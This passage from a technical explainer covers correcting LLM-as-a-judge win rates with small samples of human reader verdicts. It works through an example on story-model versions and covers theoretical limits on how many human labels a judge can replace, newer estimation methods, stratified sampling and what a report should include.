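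That advantage disappears if the judge's error rates have changed. Suppose the judge now wrongly picks the new version in 20% of the pairs where readers prefer the old one, down from 30%. The true win rate is then (0.62 − 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.20) = 65%, but the old error rates still give 58%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates for several systems can bias a comparison this way, especially when the judge is weak.

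The company can avoid both problems by drawing its labelled pairs at random from the current comparison. It should then use the best weighting. Ties cause no difficulty if the judge's and the readers' ties each count as half a win, whereas the error-rate correction would need additional error rates to handle them.

### Why 79% agreement buys so little

The judge and the readers agree on 79% of pairs, but always picking the new version would already give 60%, so the agreement rate overstates how much the judge's verdict helps predict the readers'. When the judge picks the new version, readers agree in 51 of 63 pairs (81%). When it picks the old one, readers still prefer the new version in 9 of 37 (24%). The correlation between the judge's and readers' verdicts is 0.56, so knowing the judge's verdict removes only 31% (0.56 squared) of the variance in the readers' verdicts.

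Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that this correlation sets a limit for any unbiased correction of two-way verdicts that relies on random sampling. Even with unlimited model verdicts, each human verdict is worth at most

1 / (1 − correlation²)

human verdicts. In the example, this is 1 / (1 − 0.31) = 1.45, so the 100 readers' verdicts can never be worth more than 145. The 1,000 model verdicts already achieve 91% of the possible reduction in variance. With 300, the company would get 75%, and with 10,000 it would get 99%. About ten model verdicts for each human one are therefore enough for estimating a win rate, and beyond that the company should spend its money on readers.

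A better judge raises the limit, but the savings are large only when agreement is very high. The table assumes two evenly matched versions and a judge that errs equally often in both directions.

| Agreement with readers | Correlation squared | Most that 100 readers' verdicts can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.16 | 119 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 156 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 278 |
| 95% | 0.81 | 526 |

Readers often disagree about stories, so no judge can agree with individual readers 95% of the time. A panel's majority verdict is easier to predict, but each verdict requires several readings.

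### When the judge is no better than the system

Dorner and colleagues also show more generally that if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, correction can save at most half of the human verdicts otherwise needed. This limit applies when the judge's agreement rate with people is at least 50% but no higher than the system's own score.

Suppose a system answers 85% of factual questions correctly, and a judge's marks agree with expert marks 80% of the time. Marking every answer as correct would agree with the experts 85% of the time, more often than the judge does. The judge's marks can still carry some information, but their squared correlation with the expert marks cannot exceed 0.5. Combining the two sets of marks can therefore at most double the effective number of expert marks, since 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2.

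In a pairwise comparison, the system's score is its win rate. The company's example does not meet the condition, because the judge's 79% agreement with readers is higher than the new version's 60% win rate. A judge could therefore in principle save more than half of the human verdicts in such a comparison, but this one can't, since its limit is 1.45. The condition would be met if readers preferred the new version in 85% of pairs and the judge agreed with them on 80%.

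In tests on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge, the limit came close to two for some systems but never reached it. On multiple-choice questions it was often much lower, and it exceeded two only when strong models judged a far weaker one. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and a judge that agrees more closely with people would save more human verdicts. The theorem still applies to newer judges, so they can exceed two only if they are better at judging than the newest systems are at the task. This is possible where checking an answer is much easier than producing one.

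In the multiple-choice tests, the savings were consistently larger when a judge gave the probability that an answer was correct instead of a plain yes or no, though they were still below half for the strongest systems. The company could get similarly graded verdicts by averaging a judge's verdicts on both orders of each pair, or the votes of several judges. It could then check on the labelled pairs whether this raises the correlation with the readers' verdicts.

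### Limits on the judge's errors, and better choices of items

Two newer methods use additional assumptions to try to get more from a small number of human verdicts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the system's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, but allows the error rates to vary only within set limits, which by default come from the labelled items. In the company's example, the method would assume that the judge picks the new version between about 78% and 89% of the time when readers prefer it, and between about 23% and 39% of the time when they don't.

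The limits prevent implausible estimates when there are few labels. If the limits are wrong, they bias the result, and a larger sample of model verdicts won't reveal the bias. The method reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. A version with separate limits for different levels of judge confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. The largest gains occurred mainly when labels were scarce.

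*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) instead selects which items people should label to estimate how well a judge's grades correlate with human ones. The method draws 20 random sets of items and calculates, for each set, how well the judge's grades correlate with those of other models. People then label only the set whose correlation is closest to that of the whole collection.

Across 15 datasets, this method reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with random selection, which would save about a third of the labels. It assumes that a set typical of how models agree with one another is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. Shared errors could weaken that link. The method is useful for deciding whether a judge is good enough to use, but correcting the win rate still requires a random sample.

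### Dividing the work

For the win rate, readers should compare a random sample of all the pairs, including those on which every judge agrees, because the judges can all make the same mistake. The company should plan the sample size as if it had no judge. If a pilot shows savings like those in the example, and the judge compares ten times as many pairs as the readers do, about 140 verdicts from readers could replace the 194 needed to detect a true win rate of 60%. This saving is modest for story readers but worth more when the verdicts come from dietitians.

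If readers also settle doubtful pairs, such as those where the verdict changes with the order of the outputs or the judges disagree, the company can't treat all the labelled pairs as one random sample. Suppose the judge picks the same winner in both orders in 800 of 1,000 pairs, and its overall win rate for the new version is 62%. Readers compare a random 60 of these 800 pairs and a random 40 of the other 200.

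| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Pairs readers compared | Judge's excess wins for the new version | Excess, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same winner in both orders | 80% | 60 | 3 | 5 |
| Winner changed with the order | 20% | 40 | 8 | 20 |

The correct adjustment weights each group by its share of all pairs, which gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 points and a win rate of 54%. Pooling the 100 labelled pairs would give an adjustment of 11 points and a win rate of 51%, because the doubtful pairs would count twice as much as they should.

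Each new version of the story model needs new verdicts from readers, because the judge may make different errors on that version's stories. Kim and colleagues likewise recommend measuring errors separately for every combination of judge and system. New kinds of writing prompt also require new verdicts. If only the judge or its instructions change, the company can rerun the judge on the pairs that readers have already compared, at almost no cost. It should do this whenever the provider updates the judge model, and at regular intervals, because the provider may change the model without announcing it.

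The report should name the judge and its version, print the prompt, and state how the company chose the pairs for readers. It should give the judge's raw win rate, the readers' win rate, and the corrected win rate with its interval. It should include the four counts of agreement and disagreement, here 51, 9, 12 and 28, separately for each group if the company sampled doubtful pairs more heavily. With those counts and the number of pairs that only the judge compared, anyone can recalculate every correction in the example and see the direction of the judge's bias.
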